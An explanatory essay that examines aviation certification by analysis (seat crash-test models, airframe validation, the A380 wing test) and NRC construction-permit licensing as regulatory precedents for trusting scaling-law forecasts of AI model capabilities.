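# Certification by analysis in aviation and pre-construction nuclear licensing as precedents for AI capability forecasts

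## When a prediction replaces a test: the basic ideas

Certification by analysis means using a validated calculation to replace some or all of the physical testing usually needed to show that a product meets a safety rule. Aircraft makers use it for seats, parts of the airframe and antennas. Reactor designers rely on it more heavily because putting a full-size plant through an accident would be dangerous and prohibitively expensive. In both industries, a government regulator decides how far to trust the calculation. Artificial intelligence may need a similar decision, since developers try to predict what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

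Engineers share a set of terms for discussing when a regulator may rely on a calculation about something that nobody has tested or that does not yet exist. Most of the definitions below follow *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a memorandum on aircraft structures from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU. EASA finds the name "certification by analysis" a little misleading because it suggests that testing disappears. Usually there is less testing, and the remaining tests serve to show that the calculation can be trusted.

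### An antenna cover as an example

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fix a smooth cover over a satellite antenna on the roof of an airliner that already has its approval. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, set other engineers this exercise. Their cover is about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high, and pins hold it to the fuselage. The manufacturer has to show that the pins will hold. (The speeds and air pressures below come from the exercise; the forces on the pins are invented for illustration.)

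One computer program calculates how air flows over the cover and presses on it, and another calculates the force on each pin. At a cruising speed of Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound), the calculated force on the most heavily loaded pin is 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a one-tonne car.

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. The flow program divides the air into small cells and solves approximate equations in each. As the cells shrink, the error should shrink at a rate known from theory. For one common type of method, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error falls more slowly, the program probably contains a mistake. These checks don't require an aircraft or a wind tunnel, and a program can pass all of them while solving the wrong equations.

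Validation means checking how closely a model's results match reality for its intended use. The manufacturer might put a physical model of the cover in a wind tunnel and compare measured pressures with calculated ones. For airframes, engineers usually work up from small samples of material to whole components, comparing test and calculation at each level. They customarily accept calculated deformations within 5% of the measured ones, and strains (local stretching) within 10%, though EASA treats neither figure as a hard limit. The intended use matters because a model that gets the steady pressure on the cover right may still be useless for predicting whether the cover makes the tail shake.

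EASA also wants analysts to finish their calculation before they see the test result, so that they cannot adjust one to match the other. A prediction made this way is called a blind prediction.

If calculation and test disagree, the engineers may calibrate the model, which means adjusting its parameters so that it agrees better with measured data. This is sound when a separate measurement justifies the change, for example by showing that the pin fittings are less stiff than the engineers assumed. If they instead adjust whichever parameter improves the fit, the model may match that one set of tests and fail everywhere else. For the same reason, data used for calibration are poor evidence for validating the model.

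The validation domain is the range of conditions in which the manufacturer has compared the model with test data. Say the wind-tunnel tests stopped at Mach 0.85, but the cover must also survive a dive at Mach 0.96. Using the model at that speed is extrapolation, meaning use outside its validation domain. In the exercise, the pressure of the oncoming air in the dive is about 1.6 times its cruising value. Scaling the load in proportion gives 16 kilonewtons on the pin, but this works only if the air flows over the cover in the same pattern. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves strengthen and move, changing that pattern, and data from Mach 0.85 may give little warning of the change.

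A safety margin is the gap kept between a predicted value and the legal limit to allow for error. Large aeroplanes must generally withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, so the pin, with a predicted load of 16 kilonewtons, has to bear 24. If it can bear 30, the true load could exceed the prediction by a quarter, reaching 20 kilonewtons, before the design broke the rule. EASA explains that such factors come mostly from experience and seldom from calculating probabilities.

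If regulators forbade extrapolation, calculations could cover only conditions already tested and would replace few tests. Bekemeyer and colleagues define a model's "predictive capability" as its use, with the relevant uncertainties included, under conditions where nobody has validated it, and they regard this as fundamental to certification by analysis. The practical dispute is about how far outside the tested range a model may be used, and on what grounds.

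### Natural variation and lack of knowledge

Two pins from the same factory will not be exactly equally strong. Engineers call this natural variation aleatory uncertainty, and it can be handled well with statistics. Engineers measure a batch of pins, describe the spread in strength, run the model thousands of times with strengths drawn from that spread, and report the range of results.

Lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, is harder to handle. Flow programs use a simplified account of turbulence because nobody fully understands it. Running a program ten thousand times does not help if every run contains the same simplification, because the results may cluster tightly around a wrong answer. More experiments can reduce this uncertainty. Until someone does them, engineers usually rely on cautious assumptions and a generous safety margin. EASA observed in 2020 that fully probabilistic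 methods were still mostly confined to research, and that structural engineers dealt with uncertainty in their analyses largely through safety factors.

The distinction matters for extrapolation because repeated tests inside the validation domain show how much results scatter there, but not whether a new effect begins just outside it.

### How aircraft and reactors get approval

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's approval of the design. EASA (2026) outlines the process. The manufacturer applies, the agency assembles a team of experts, and the two sides agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. Certification plans then set out how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, by test, calculation or both. The manufacturer carries out the plans, and the agency examines the evidence and issues the certificate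 if the design complies. For structures, EASA accepts either tests alone or analysis supported by tests. Most manufacturers combine tests and analysis, because testing every critical condition would take too many specimens. The agency urges them to raise any doubt about whether analysis will be enough before they commit money to a plan with or without a test programme. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates.

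A US reactor on the traditional route needs two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first, a construction permit, allows the company to build the reactor but not to operate it. The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) reviewed an early permit of this kind, for the Fermi 1 reactor on Lake Erie. The design may still have gaps at this stage. Under the regulation on construction permits, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the company will resolve the open safety questions by the end of construction, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the company specifically asks for that approval. The second permission is the operating licence, for which the company submits its complete safety analysis and the NRC judges the final design afresh. The statute, OpenJurist's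 *42 USC 2235*, also requires the NRC to find that the builders followed the application and that the plant will operate in line with it and with the rules.

In 1989, the NRC added three options alongside the two-step process: early permits for sites, certification of standard designs, and a combined licence (Federal Register, 2007). In March 2026 it finished a further set of rules, Part 53, which is open to any reactor technology, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Part 53 also includes construction permits, with the same warning that permission to build does not approve the safety of the design (Syfert, *10 C.F.R. § 53.1336*).

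Nuclear licensing is changing quickly under a presidential order to speed it up. In July, NRC (2026) proposed letting some early site work begin once it has formally accepted an application for review. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, this would cover parts of a plant without safety significance. In November, Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported a rule that concentrates the NRC's independent expert committee on novel designs and significant safety issues. A change made in October bears more directly on the value of testing, because it lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that a design's safety functions work. It is intended for designs that one of those departments has already tested, and the applicant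 must still account for every relevant difference between the earlier reactor and the new one.

### Rules, guidance and legal weight

A binding rule creates an obligation, and a company that fails to meet it can be refused a licence or lose the one it has. Guidance describes one way of meeting the rule that the regulator expects to accept. A company may choose another way, but must then persuade the regulator that it works. The FAA's advice on replacing seat crash tests with computer models is guidance. EASA's memorandum is also guidance, and expressly creates no legal obligation. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it in December 2025 as under review after public comment.

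Guidance can make a method of prediction respectable, but a prediction has legal weight only if a binding rule attaches a consequence to it. These consequences come in three degrees.

The lightest obligation is to report an error. US rules on emergency core cooling, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, cover the evaluation model, which is the set of computer programs, inputs and assumptions used to calculate what would happen in an accident. When a reactor's operator finds an error in its model, it must estimate how far the error shifts the calculated peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. If the shift exceeds 50 °F, the operator has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action, even though the reactor itself has not become hotter. The sizes of errors are added regardless of direction, so one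 of +30 °F and another of −30 °F count as 60 °F.

A prediction matters more when a regulator relies on it to allow the next step. The NRC does this when it issues a construction permit based on a forecast that the company will solve its remaining safety problems. It can still refuse an operating licence if the forecast is wrong, and the company then bears much of the cost because it has built a plant it isn't allowed to run.

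A prediction carries the most weight when it settles compliance. Under the same core-cooling rules, the legal limit of 2,200 °F on peak cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident applies to the calculated value, and nobody will break the largest pipe of a working reactor to check it. The rules therefore require the company, in the standard form of the analysis, to compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the result and show a high probability that the true values stay within the limits (eCFR).

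It seems reasonable to require more evidence when a prediction has more legal weight. A false alarm that triggers a report creates some unnecessary paperwork, but when a prediction is used to decide compliance, there may be no later check to catch an error.

### Capability forecasts and scaling laws

A capability forecast is a prediction, made before an AI model is trained, of what it will be able to do. Many such forecasts start from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to the computation, data or size used in training. For language models the error is usually the "loss", which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before. A simple version is a power law:

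L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, and C is the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows without limit. A and α (alpha) are positive constants; A sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and α sets how fast it falls. Developers train a series of small models, measure their losses, and choose the values of E, A and α that fit best. They then put in the planned model's much larger C to calculate its expected loss. If α were 0.05, using ten times the computation would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

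The engineering terms carry over fairly well to AI forecasts. Calibration is fitting the three constants. Validation is predicting the loss of a model left out of the fit and then measuring it. The small models define the validation domain, and a forecast for a model a hundred times larger is extrapolation. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values will end with slightly different losses, which is natural variation. Uncertainty about whether the curve keeps its shape at a scale nobody has tried comes from a lack of knowledge.

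Scaling laws have weaker theoretical support than the airflow predictions for the antenna cover. The equations of airflow come from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which holds at Mach 0.96 as well as at Mach 0.85, so the doubt is about the approximations. A scaling law is a curve fitted to past data, and no theory of similar standing guarantees that it will continue to hold.

A regulator would care about a model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, rather than its loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Predicting such an ability from loss takes a second forecast with its own errors. The measured ability also depends on elicitation, which is the further training, prompting and tools used to bring out what a trained model can do, so two teams could test the same model and honestly report different abilities. Forecasters' record so far is mixed,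 and is better for loss than for particular skills.

### Two limits on the comparison

Aviation is a weaker precedent than the phrase "certification by analysis" suggests. Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center and want more use of analysis, write that aircraft certification is still "fundamentally built upon physical testing". Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, but the aircraft themselves had already been certified. Most accepted uses of analysis similarly involve a change to a product whose earlier version was tested. A new AI model trained with far more computation than any before it seems more like a new airliner than a modified version of a tested one.

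Nuclear licensing comes closer, since the NRC lets companies build reactors that exist only on paper. But they need further permission to operate them, and this separation does much to keep people safe. A reactor on the two-step route has no fuel in it until it has an operating licence. An AI model has no equally safe unfinished state, because its developer can run it partway through training, and the finished model can be used or stolen on the day training ends.

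## Aircraft seats: crash tests replaced by computer models

Manufacturers normally show that a seat will protect its occupant in a survivable crash by crash-testing it on a sled with a dummy strapped in. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (Advisory Circular 20-146A, 2018) describes when a computer model may replace the sled test. It is a useful first case because it gives numerical criteria for how accurate the model must be.

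The circular is guidance, and permission to use analysis comes from the binding rule on seats. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.561 General*, requires that a seat pass dynamic tests or that its maker offer "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar seat type". The American rule is almost identical. Neither rule lets a manufacturer rely on calculation without an earlier crash test. EASA also accepts the FAA's circular as a way to meet the European rule, according to Sassofia's *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022).

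When the FAA proposed a dynamic test rule for the seats of small aeroplanes in December 1986, it said there were not enough data to let numerical analysis replace the tests. It worded the rule to allow analysis once the techniques had improved. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2003) set out a procedure more than 16 years later, in May 2003. A consortium of companies, universities, research institutes and government bodies had worked out the method. The 2018 circular replaced that edition, and the current text, the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024), includes changes issued in November 2024.

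### The tests and the injury limits

The FAA's *Dynamic Evaluation of Seat Restraint Systems and Occupant Protection on Transport Airplanes* (2015) describes two basic sled tests, both using a dummy that represents a man of average size. One simulates a mainly downward impact, with a peak deceleration of at least 14 g (14 times the acceleration of gravity). The other simulates a mainly forward impact at 16 g or more, after engineers have twisted the floor under the seat as a crash might. For seats arranged in rows, engineers also run a forward test with one row behind another to see what the dummy's head hits.

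Two of the injury limits matter most here. The compressive load on the dummy's lower spine must not exceed 1,500 lb, and the head injury criterion, or HIC, must not exceed 1,000. HIC combines the strength of a blow to the head with its duration:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Time is in seconds and acceleration is in g. The analyst picks the start t₁ and end t₂ that give the highest result. An average of 65.3 g over 20 milliseconds gives an HIC of about 690. The exponent magnifies errors in acceleration, so a 10% higher average over the same time raises HIC by about 27%.

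The circular uses "occupant" to mean the test dummy. A validated seat model therefore predicts what a dummy's instruments would record in a sled test, but the validation does not show how well those readings reflect injuries to people.

### What a model may replace

The FAA permits two uses of computer models. In the first, the manufacturer models many versions of a seat to find the worst case, varying, for example, the number of occupied places, the cushion or the points where the belts attach. It must then crash-test that worst case. This reduces the number of tests, but if the model ranks the versions incorrectly, the manufacturer could test the wrong seat.

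In the second use, the model replaces a test. The manufacturer must already have a baseline seat that passed its dynamic tests, and it uses the model to show that a modified version also complies. The modification may change the shape or material of parts, including those that carry the main crash loads. It may also change how the seat is installed in the cabin, in which case the model is mainly used to calculate the head injury criterion (HIC). For example, a manufacturer might have tested a seat behind a rigid wall and now want to install it behind something softer, which the head would strike at the same speed.

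The FAA limits how much a structural change may reduce a part's ultimate margin of safety, which it defines as strength divided by load, minus one. A bracket that can bear 1,400 lb under a load of 1,000 lb has a margin of 0.4. If the baseline margin is 0.5 or less, a change may remove at most a quarter of it, so this bracket must keep a margin of at least 0.3. If the baseline margin is between 0.5 and 1.0, a change may remove up to half of it. In both ranges, the part must keep a margin of at least 0.1 after the change.

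Some changes still require a crash test. A manufacturer must run a new series of tests if it significantly alters the material of the seat-to-floor attachments or how they transfer load. The same kind of change to other joints and fittings also requires tests, because these parts carry high loads through paths that are hard to model. A cabin change that makes the occupant's head strike at a much higher speed will probably require a test too.

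### Validating the model

Before comparing the model with a crash test, the analysts verify it. The program divides the seat into small elements, and the analysts check that the results barely change when they use smaller ones. To save computing time, they may add fictitious mass to the smallest elements, but the FAA recommends limiting the added mass to 5% for critical components.

Manufacturers then compare the model with the original dynamic tests. The FAA does not count calibration as validation. It also does not accept a model validated against another model, even if that other model had passed validation. The FAA does not explain this rule in the circular, but one reason for it is that errors can compound. If the first model gives a load 10% below the test and the second gives one 10% below the first, each looks acceptable, but the second is 19% below the test. Two models can also agree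 because they share a wrong assumption.

The seat under analysis must resemble the one in the test. The FAA rules out using results from a four-legged seat to validate a model of a three-legged one, or using a model validated in forward impacts to assess downward ones. The manufacturer and the FAA should agree on the validation criteria before the work starts and write them into the certification plan. The circular suggests these tolerances:

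| Quantity | Agreement between model and test |
| --- | --- |
| Peak load on the floor, where critical | within 10% |
| Deformation of critical parts | within 10% |
| Peak belt load | within 10% |
| Peak spine load | within 10% |
| HIC | within 100 units |
| Start and end of the interval used for HIC | within 5 milliseconds |
| Speed of head contact | within 10% |
| Place of head contact | should match |

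The original June 2018 text of the FAA's *AC 20-146A* let the FAA and a manufacturer agree in advance on a different tolerance for floor loads. The 2024 change extended that option to deformation, belt load, spine load and the head injury criterion (HIC). Agreeing in advance keeps a manufacturer from choosing a tolerance after it has seen the error. The protection is incomplete because the FAA may still accept a model that misses some of the criteria if its engineers judge that the misses do not matter. The FAA asks for explanations backed by data and warns its staff against rationalisations.

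A matching peak isn't enough either, since a model can reach the right maximum at the wrong time or for the wrong reason. The FAA therefore suggests comparing the whole curve of, say, load against time. Write m for the measured curve and c for the calculated one, and let I_mm, I_cc and I_mc be the averages over time of m², c² and m × c. Then:

M = √(I_cc / I_mm) − 1

P = (1/π) × arccos(I_mc / √(I_mm × I_cc))

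C = √(M² + P²)

M measures the difference in the curves' overall size, P measures the difference in their timing, and C combines the two. A calculated curve with exactly the right shape but 10% too tall has M = 0.1, P = 0 and C = 10%, which is the highest C the FAA normally accepts. In one of its examples, the peaks differ by only 0.3%, but C is 60.4% and the model clearly doesn't reproduce the tested event.

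A model's predictions of failure are harder to validate. If the test seats never broke or bent permanently, the FAA has little confidence that the model can predict failure. A seat that passes its certification test has by definition not failed badly, so the most readily available data are the least informative about where the structure would break. Manufacturers can get the missing data by breaking small samples and single components, then check the model against the results.

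The FAA handles variation in materials separately. During validation, analysts may enter typical material strengths, which should be close to those of the seat tested on the sled. When the model replaces a test, they must enter lower strengths for parts in the main load path, values that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. They must also use the same software version and hardware as in the validation, or validate the model again.

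In the circular's worked example, a dummy in a lap belt faces a foam-covered wall 25 inches ahead. The sled test gave a HIC of 700 and the model 650. Peak head acceleration was 82.3 g in the test and 83.8 g in the model, and the curve error was 9.8%. These differences are all within tolerance, some barely. The model's average acceleration over the interval used for HIC was 12% too low, at 57.2 g against 65.3 g, but its interval was 5 milliseconds longer, so the two errors partly cancelled. The FAA sets no percentage for that average and treats the example as a success. The software's developer had supplied no formal statement of verification, so the user attested that the program was fit for the purpose.

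### Working limits below the legal limits

Two crash tests of the same seat will not give the same result. To allow for this, the FAA recommends working limits below the legal ones. Repeated tests of seat cushions give spine loads that vary by about ±125 lb, a total spread of 250 lb. The FAA assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 42 lb, which amounts to treating the spread as six standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 95% of results fall below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average. For 95% of tests to stay under 1,500 lb, the average can therefore be no higher than:

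1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 lb

HIC varies by about ±200 units, so its standard deviation is about 67, and the same method gives:

1,000 − 1.645 × 67 ≈ 890 units

These figures become the highest values a model may produce when it replaces a test. The recommendation is also that manufacturers should validate models using only seats that scored below these figures on the sled. The same subtraction would work for any forecast with measured scatter, including an AI forecast.

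The working limit depends heavily on how many standard deviations the ±125 lb range covers, and the FAA does not give the number of tests behind that range. If it covered only two standard deviations on each side, the standard deviation would be 62.5 lb and the working limit would fall to about 1,400 lb.

The working limits allow for scatter between tests, but not for a model that consistently predicts too little. The FAA has a second deduction for such models, which now applies to only one of the two dummies manufacturers use. They subtract any under-prediction found in validation from the working limit if they use the Hybrid II, but not if they use the FAA Hybrid III, a version of the Hybrid III with a spine modified for aircraft tests.

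| Validation result | Limit with Hybrid II | Limit with FAA Hybrid III |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spine load: test 1,400 lb, model 1,350 lb | 1,380 lb | 1,430 lb |
| Spine load: test 1,400 lb, model 1,450 lb | 1,430 lb | 1,430 lb |
| HIC: test 850, model 800 | 840 | 890 |
| HIC: test 850, model 900 | 890 | 890 |

Suppose the model in the first row also predicts 50 lb too low for the modified seat. With the deduction, the highest acceptable prediction of 1,380 lb means an average of 1,430 lb on the sled, and about one test in twenty would exceed the legal limit. Without the deduction, a prediction of 1,430 lb means an average of 1,480 lb, and about one test in three would exceed the limit. For HIC, the tolerance allows a model to predict up to 100 units too low. A model with an error of 100 units could predict 890 for a seat that averages 990, and that seat would fail more than two tests in five.

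The FAA's June 2018 text applied the deduction to both dummies. In its summary of the 2024 change, the FAA mentioned modifying the use of the Hybrid III but gave no reason. A fair argument for dropping the deduction is that one test can't distinguish a persistent fault in the model from ordinary scatter. With a standard deviation of 67, even a perfect model would miss a single HIC test by more than 50 units about 45% of the time. But that argument applies equally to the Hybrid II.

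The 2003 edition was stricter about HIC. *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (Pellettiere, 2012), a set of slides by the FAA's chief adviser on crash dynamics, listed its terms for cases where the head would hit a new surface. The tested and predicted values both had to be below 700 and within 50 units of each other. A worked example from that time, in the FAA's *Occupant Trajectory and HIC* (2003), had 694 in the test and 706 in the model. The later example would have narrowly failed the old terms because its tested value was exactly 700. Pellettiere complained that the first edition lacked detail on what counted as valid. The 2018 edition gave more detail and derived its limit from test scatter, but it also reduced the required margin below the legal limit from 300 units to 110.

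### A published comparison

Chen (2018), in *Aircraft Seat Row-to-row Head Injury Criteria (HIC) Simulation Using LS-DYNA*, compared a Boeing seat model with sled tests at two row spacings. The model had two rows of three seats, with two virtual FAA Hybrid III dummies in the back row. The seatbacks could fold forward when a head struck them, to soften the blow. Chen's group had validated the model part by part and then as a whole. For the comparison, the group matched the virtual dummies' positions as closely as it could to those of real dummies in a typical test, because the aim at this stage was to match test results, not to predict them blind.

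With the rows 37 inches apart, as at an emergency exit, the model's head accelerations and average HIC were reasonably close to the test results. But the HICs of the two real dummies differed by more than 200 units in the same test, which Chen attributed to test variability. If the FAA's standard deviation of 67 were right for this arrangement, two independent results would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. This is only one pair of dummies, and they were in different seats, but the difference suggests that results may vary more than the working limit of 890 allows for.

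The model did badly at 29 inches, a standard row. On the sled, the dummy's hands and arms pushed the seatback forward before its head hit the literature pocket. The virtual dummy's arms did not push the seatback, and its head hit the top of the back panel instead. Chen traced the problem to the stiffness of the virtual dummy's joints, which its manufacturer was investigating. Virtual dummies may well have improved since, and in 2021 the engineering society SAE revised *Analytical Methods for Aircraft Seat Design and Evaluation*, its recommended practice for judging seat models.

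The second simulation could hardly have supported a certificate under the FAA's criteria, because it put the head contact in the wrong place. But Boeing knew this only because it had run the 29-inch test. The good match at 37 inches did not reveal the problem, because the arms matter much more when space is tight. The FAA lets manufacturers use a model when a seat moves and the head takes a different path to the same surfaces, so the same kind of error could occur in ordinary certification. Whether the agency would catch it depends on how its engineers interpret "similar" conditions.

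### Head injury methods that the FAA withdrew

The FAA has itself extrapolated too far from a single test result, though in sled tests rather than computer models. The rule protects "each occupant", which the agency has usually taken to mean everyone from a small woman (taller than only 5% of women) to a large man (taller than 95% of men). The standard dummy represents only an average man. A taller person's head swings further forward and may hit something that the dummy's head misses.

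The FAA's *AC 25.562-1B* (January 2006) listed design features that the agency said would protect occupants of any height. They included effective shoulder belts, airbags, padding over the whole area a head might reach, and devices that shorten the head's path. If a seat had one of these features, the manufacturer could treat the HIC result from the average-sized dummy as valid for the full range of people, even if the dummy's head had touched nothing in the test.

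The FAA deleted the paragraph in September 2015, after more than nine years, explaining that the methods had been "issued in error" and that occupants across the required range might not have had the same protection. The methods also conflicted with a policy on front-row seats that the agency had issued less than four weeks before the 2006 circular. In that policy, the FAA chose to assess front-row seats with the average dummy alone, citing cost. The *Policy statement on acceptable methods of compliance with § 25.562(c)(5)* (2005) states that it defines no way to evaluate a specific level of head protection for people taller than that dummy.

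The 2005 policy explicitly excluded taller people from the head injury assessment for front rows. The 2006 circular claimed to cover them, but based this on a test that did not include them. Manufacturers who rely on such guidance bear some of the risk that it is wrong, because in both the 2006 circular and the one on computer models, the FAA reserves the right to require more evidence or a new design if it learns that following its advice does not produce a compliant seat.

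## Airframes and antennas: how far analysis may go beyond what was tested

The seat rule allows calculation only for a seat similar to one that has already passed a crash test. The rules for the rest of an airliner are worded more broadly, so the manufacturer and the regulator have more to disagree about.

Section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the American rule for proving structural strength. A structure must carry its limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load, normally 1.5 times as much, without breaking. According to the current text in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may rely on analysis only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must run tests at loads high enough to verify the structure's behaviour. The FAA's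 guidance, *Proof of Structure* (2014), traces the rule's basic intent to the early 1940s.

Section 25.21 covers how the aeroplane flies, including its performance, stability and stalling. The manufacturer must show compliance at every appropriate combination of weight and balance. *Proof of compliance*, in the eCFR, accepts either tests on an aeroplane of the type or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". Manufacturers cannot in practice fly every combination, so they fly some and calculate the rest.

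The strength rule depends on a method's track record with similar structures, while the flight rule depends on the accuracy of the result. On a plain reading, the flight rule also excludes any calculation not based on tests, however accurate. Neither rule specifies how much accuracy is enough.

FAA guidance narrows the strength rule. For simple parts where the load path is clear, the FAA accepts standard engineering formulas. For complex structures in modern aircraft, it considers computer models reliable "only when validated by full scale tests". A full-scale specimen has its true dimensions but can be just part of an airframe.

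A manufacturer can rely on tests alone, but the specimen it tests may be stronger than average. Where one part carries a flight load with no backup, the FAA therefore requires the manufacturer to raise the test load to allow for variation in the material. For metals, the manufacturer may use a factor of 1.15 instead of doing a detailed calculation. The part must then survive 1.5 × 1.15, or about 1.73, times the limit load.

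### From material samples to whole wings

EASA's draft memorandum on structural modelling describes how manufacturers build up evidence for a model. EASA presents much of the content as established industry practice, so the memorandum's draft status probably matters less than it would for a new requirement.

Engineers compare calculations with tests step by step, starting with small samples of material called coupons. They go on to details such as joints and the edges of access holes, then to larger pieces such as a wing panel, and finally to a complete wing or the whole aircraft. They test fewer specimens as the structures become more complicated. If the model's predictions match the test results for the joints but not for the panel, the engineers know roughly where to look for the mistake.

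Testing one specimen is rarely enough to validate a model, because if that result is unusual, the model may be wrong about all the others. EASA therefore expects repeated tests at different levels, and error bands on both the measurements and the calculations. Engineers normally accept the match if the two bands overlap completely, though EASA notes that both results could still be wrong.

Manufacturers often use the model to choose which parts and loads to test. EASA then wants the test results to confirm that choice as well as the calculated values. Otherwise, a model that misidentified the weakest point would also lead the manufacturer to test the wrong place.

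The customary tolerance is 5% for deformation and 10% for strain. The strain tolerance is wider because analysts derive strain from deformation. A result outside these tolerances may be acceptable where the structure is stronger than it needs to be.

Vibration needs another kind of comparison. Engineers shake the aircraft on the ground and record how far each point moves, then compare the pattern with the calculated one. If t stands for the measured movements and c for the calculated ones, a common measure is the modal assurance criterion:

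MAC = (t · c)² / [(t · t) × (c · c)]

The dot means multiplying the movements point by point and adding the results. Identical patterns give 1, and EASA reports that engineers often require 0.9 or 0.95. A model can still pass with a large error at one point. Suppose three points on a wing move 1, 2 and 3 units in the test, and 1, 2 and 2 in the model. The score is 121 / 126, or 0.96, even though the model understates the third point's movement by a third.

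Analysts vary the inputs one at a time or together to find out which ones matter. For flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy an aircraft, they vary inputs such as mass and stiffness. If small changes remove much of the safety margin, the manufacturer may have to do more tests on a model or in flight.

EASA examines the results of an analysis rather than approving the software, and expects the developer to verify each version of the program and the user to check every calculation. It warns that modern programs are deceptively easy to use, and that inexperienced analysts can produce results that only look right. It also expects companies to keep their data for as long as the design remains in service, which can mean decades for an airliner. A company may therefore have to store old computers to rerun the model.

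### Three cases of use

Once a model has passed validation, EASA distinguishes three cases according to how its intended use relates to the validation domain.

In the easiest case, the manufacturer uses a model only within the domain where tests validated it. EASA's example is a newly developed aircraft. The manufacturer tests the most severe load cases as far as practical, and calculates the less severe ones with a model validated by those tests.

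At the other extreme, the use lies wholly outside what was tested, and the manufacturer needs more validation, usually from new tests. EASA gives the example of a bird hitting a composite structure when all the earlier tests used metal. Composites fail differently, so the model needs a new account of how damage starts and spreads. A change of theory can also require more validation. If analysts replace a simple aerodynamic method with a detailed airflow program, the old comparisons with tests don't validate the new program, even if the aircraft is the same.

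EASA considers partial overlap between what was tested and what is being analysed the most challenging case. For example, a manufacturer might increase the permitted weight of an approved aircraft and use the existing model to calculate the effect of the higher loads. The model may still be valid, but some features may need limited new tests.

The FAA sorts structures by how much they differ from those already tested:

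| Category | Relation to tested structures | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | Significantly different design or material, or behaviour that earlier tests do not allow analysts to predict adequately | Analysis with new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design and material | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, material and stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

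EASA treats these categories as roughly equivalent to its three cases, but the FAA's categories describe how novel the design is, while EASA's cases depend on which tests the manufacturer has done. A new kind of wing starts out entirely outside the tested range, but after its own strength tests, most of the remaining calculations fall inside that range. Regulators deal with novelty mainly by requiring tests that extend the range, and they seldom rely on the model outside it.

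The two agencies also classify the weight increase differently. The FAA gives it as an example of a derivative structure, for which the original tests may be enough if the manufacturer thickens some of the parts and fasteners and keeps the layout and materials much the same. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether the calculation counts as extrapolation depends on whether one compares loads or stresses with the earlier tests. If the load on a panel rises by 5% and the manufacturer makes the panel 5% thicker, the load is beyond anything tested, but for a simple pull the stress in the material is unchanged. The FAA asks manufacturers to compare both.

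A fixed threshold would leave less to judgement. EASA suggests, for example, requiring more tests when the predicted strain exceeds 80% of the maximum allowed. At 80%, the true strain would have to be 25% higher than predicted to reach the limit, so an error within the usual 10% would still leave it below the limit.

Small changes can also add up. Five successive load increases of 4% raise the load by about 22%, although each looks minor. EASA says the manufacturer should examine the cumulative effect and may need new validation. The same problem would arise if an AI developer justified each new model by comparing it only with its immediate predecessor.

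There is no formula for deciding how similar a design must be to one already tested. The FAA also considers what would happen to the aeroplane if the part failed, and EASA admits that deciding what is similar enough can lead to long discussions with manufacturers.

### The A380 wing and the 787 wing join

In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of a full-size A380 test airframe in Toulouse. Airbus had calculated that they would carry the required 1.5 times limit load. One wing broke between the inner and outer engines, at a load between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit. Alain Garcia, then head of engineering at Airbus, said this was within 3% of the target and showed how accurate the computer model was.

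An error of about 3% is impressive for a prediction of when something as large and complicated as a wing will break, but the structure still fell short of the legal requirement. Aircraft makers have a strong incentive to save weight by designing wings that only just pass, so a small error in the wrong direction is enough to make a wing fail.

Suppose calculated breaking loads are right on average, with a standard deviation of 3% (an invented figure). A wing designed to break at exactly 1.5 times limit load would break below that load half the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the designer would have to aim for about 1.58 times limit load. The FAA's working limits for seats use the same arithmetic.

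A failure below ultimate load does not automatically require a repeat test. The FAA expects the manufacturer to investigate the cause, and whether more tests are needed depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis. Airbus took this approach. Garcia said it had already refined the structure of later wings and would use the model, calibrated on the broken wing, to prove that production wings were strong enough. Airbus later announced reinforcements weighing about 30 kilograms, and EASA and the FAA certified the aircraft in December 2006.

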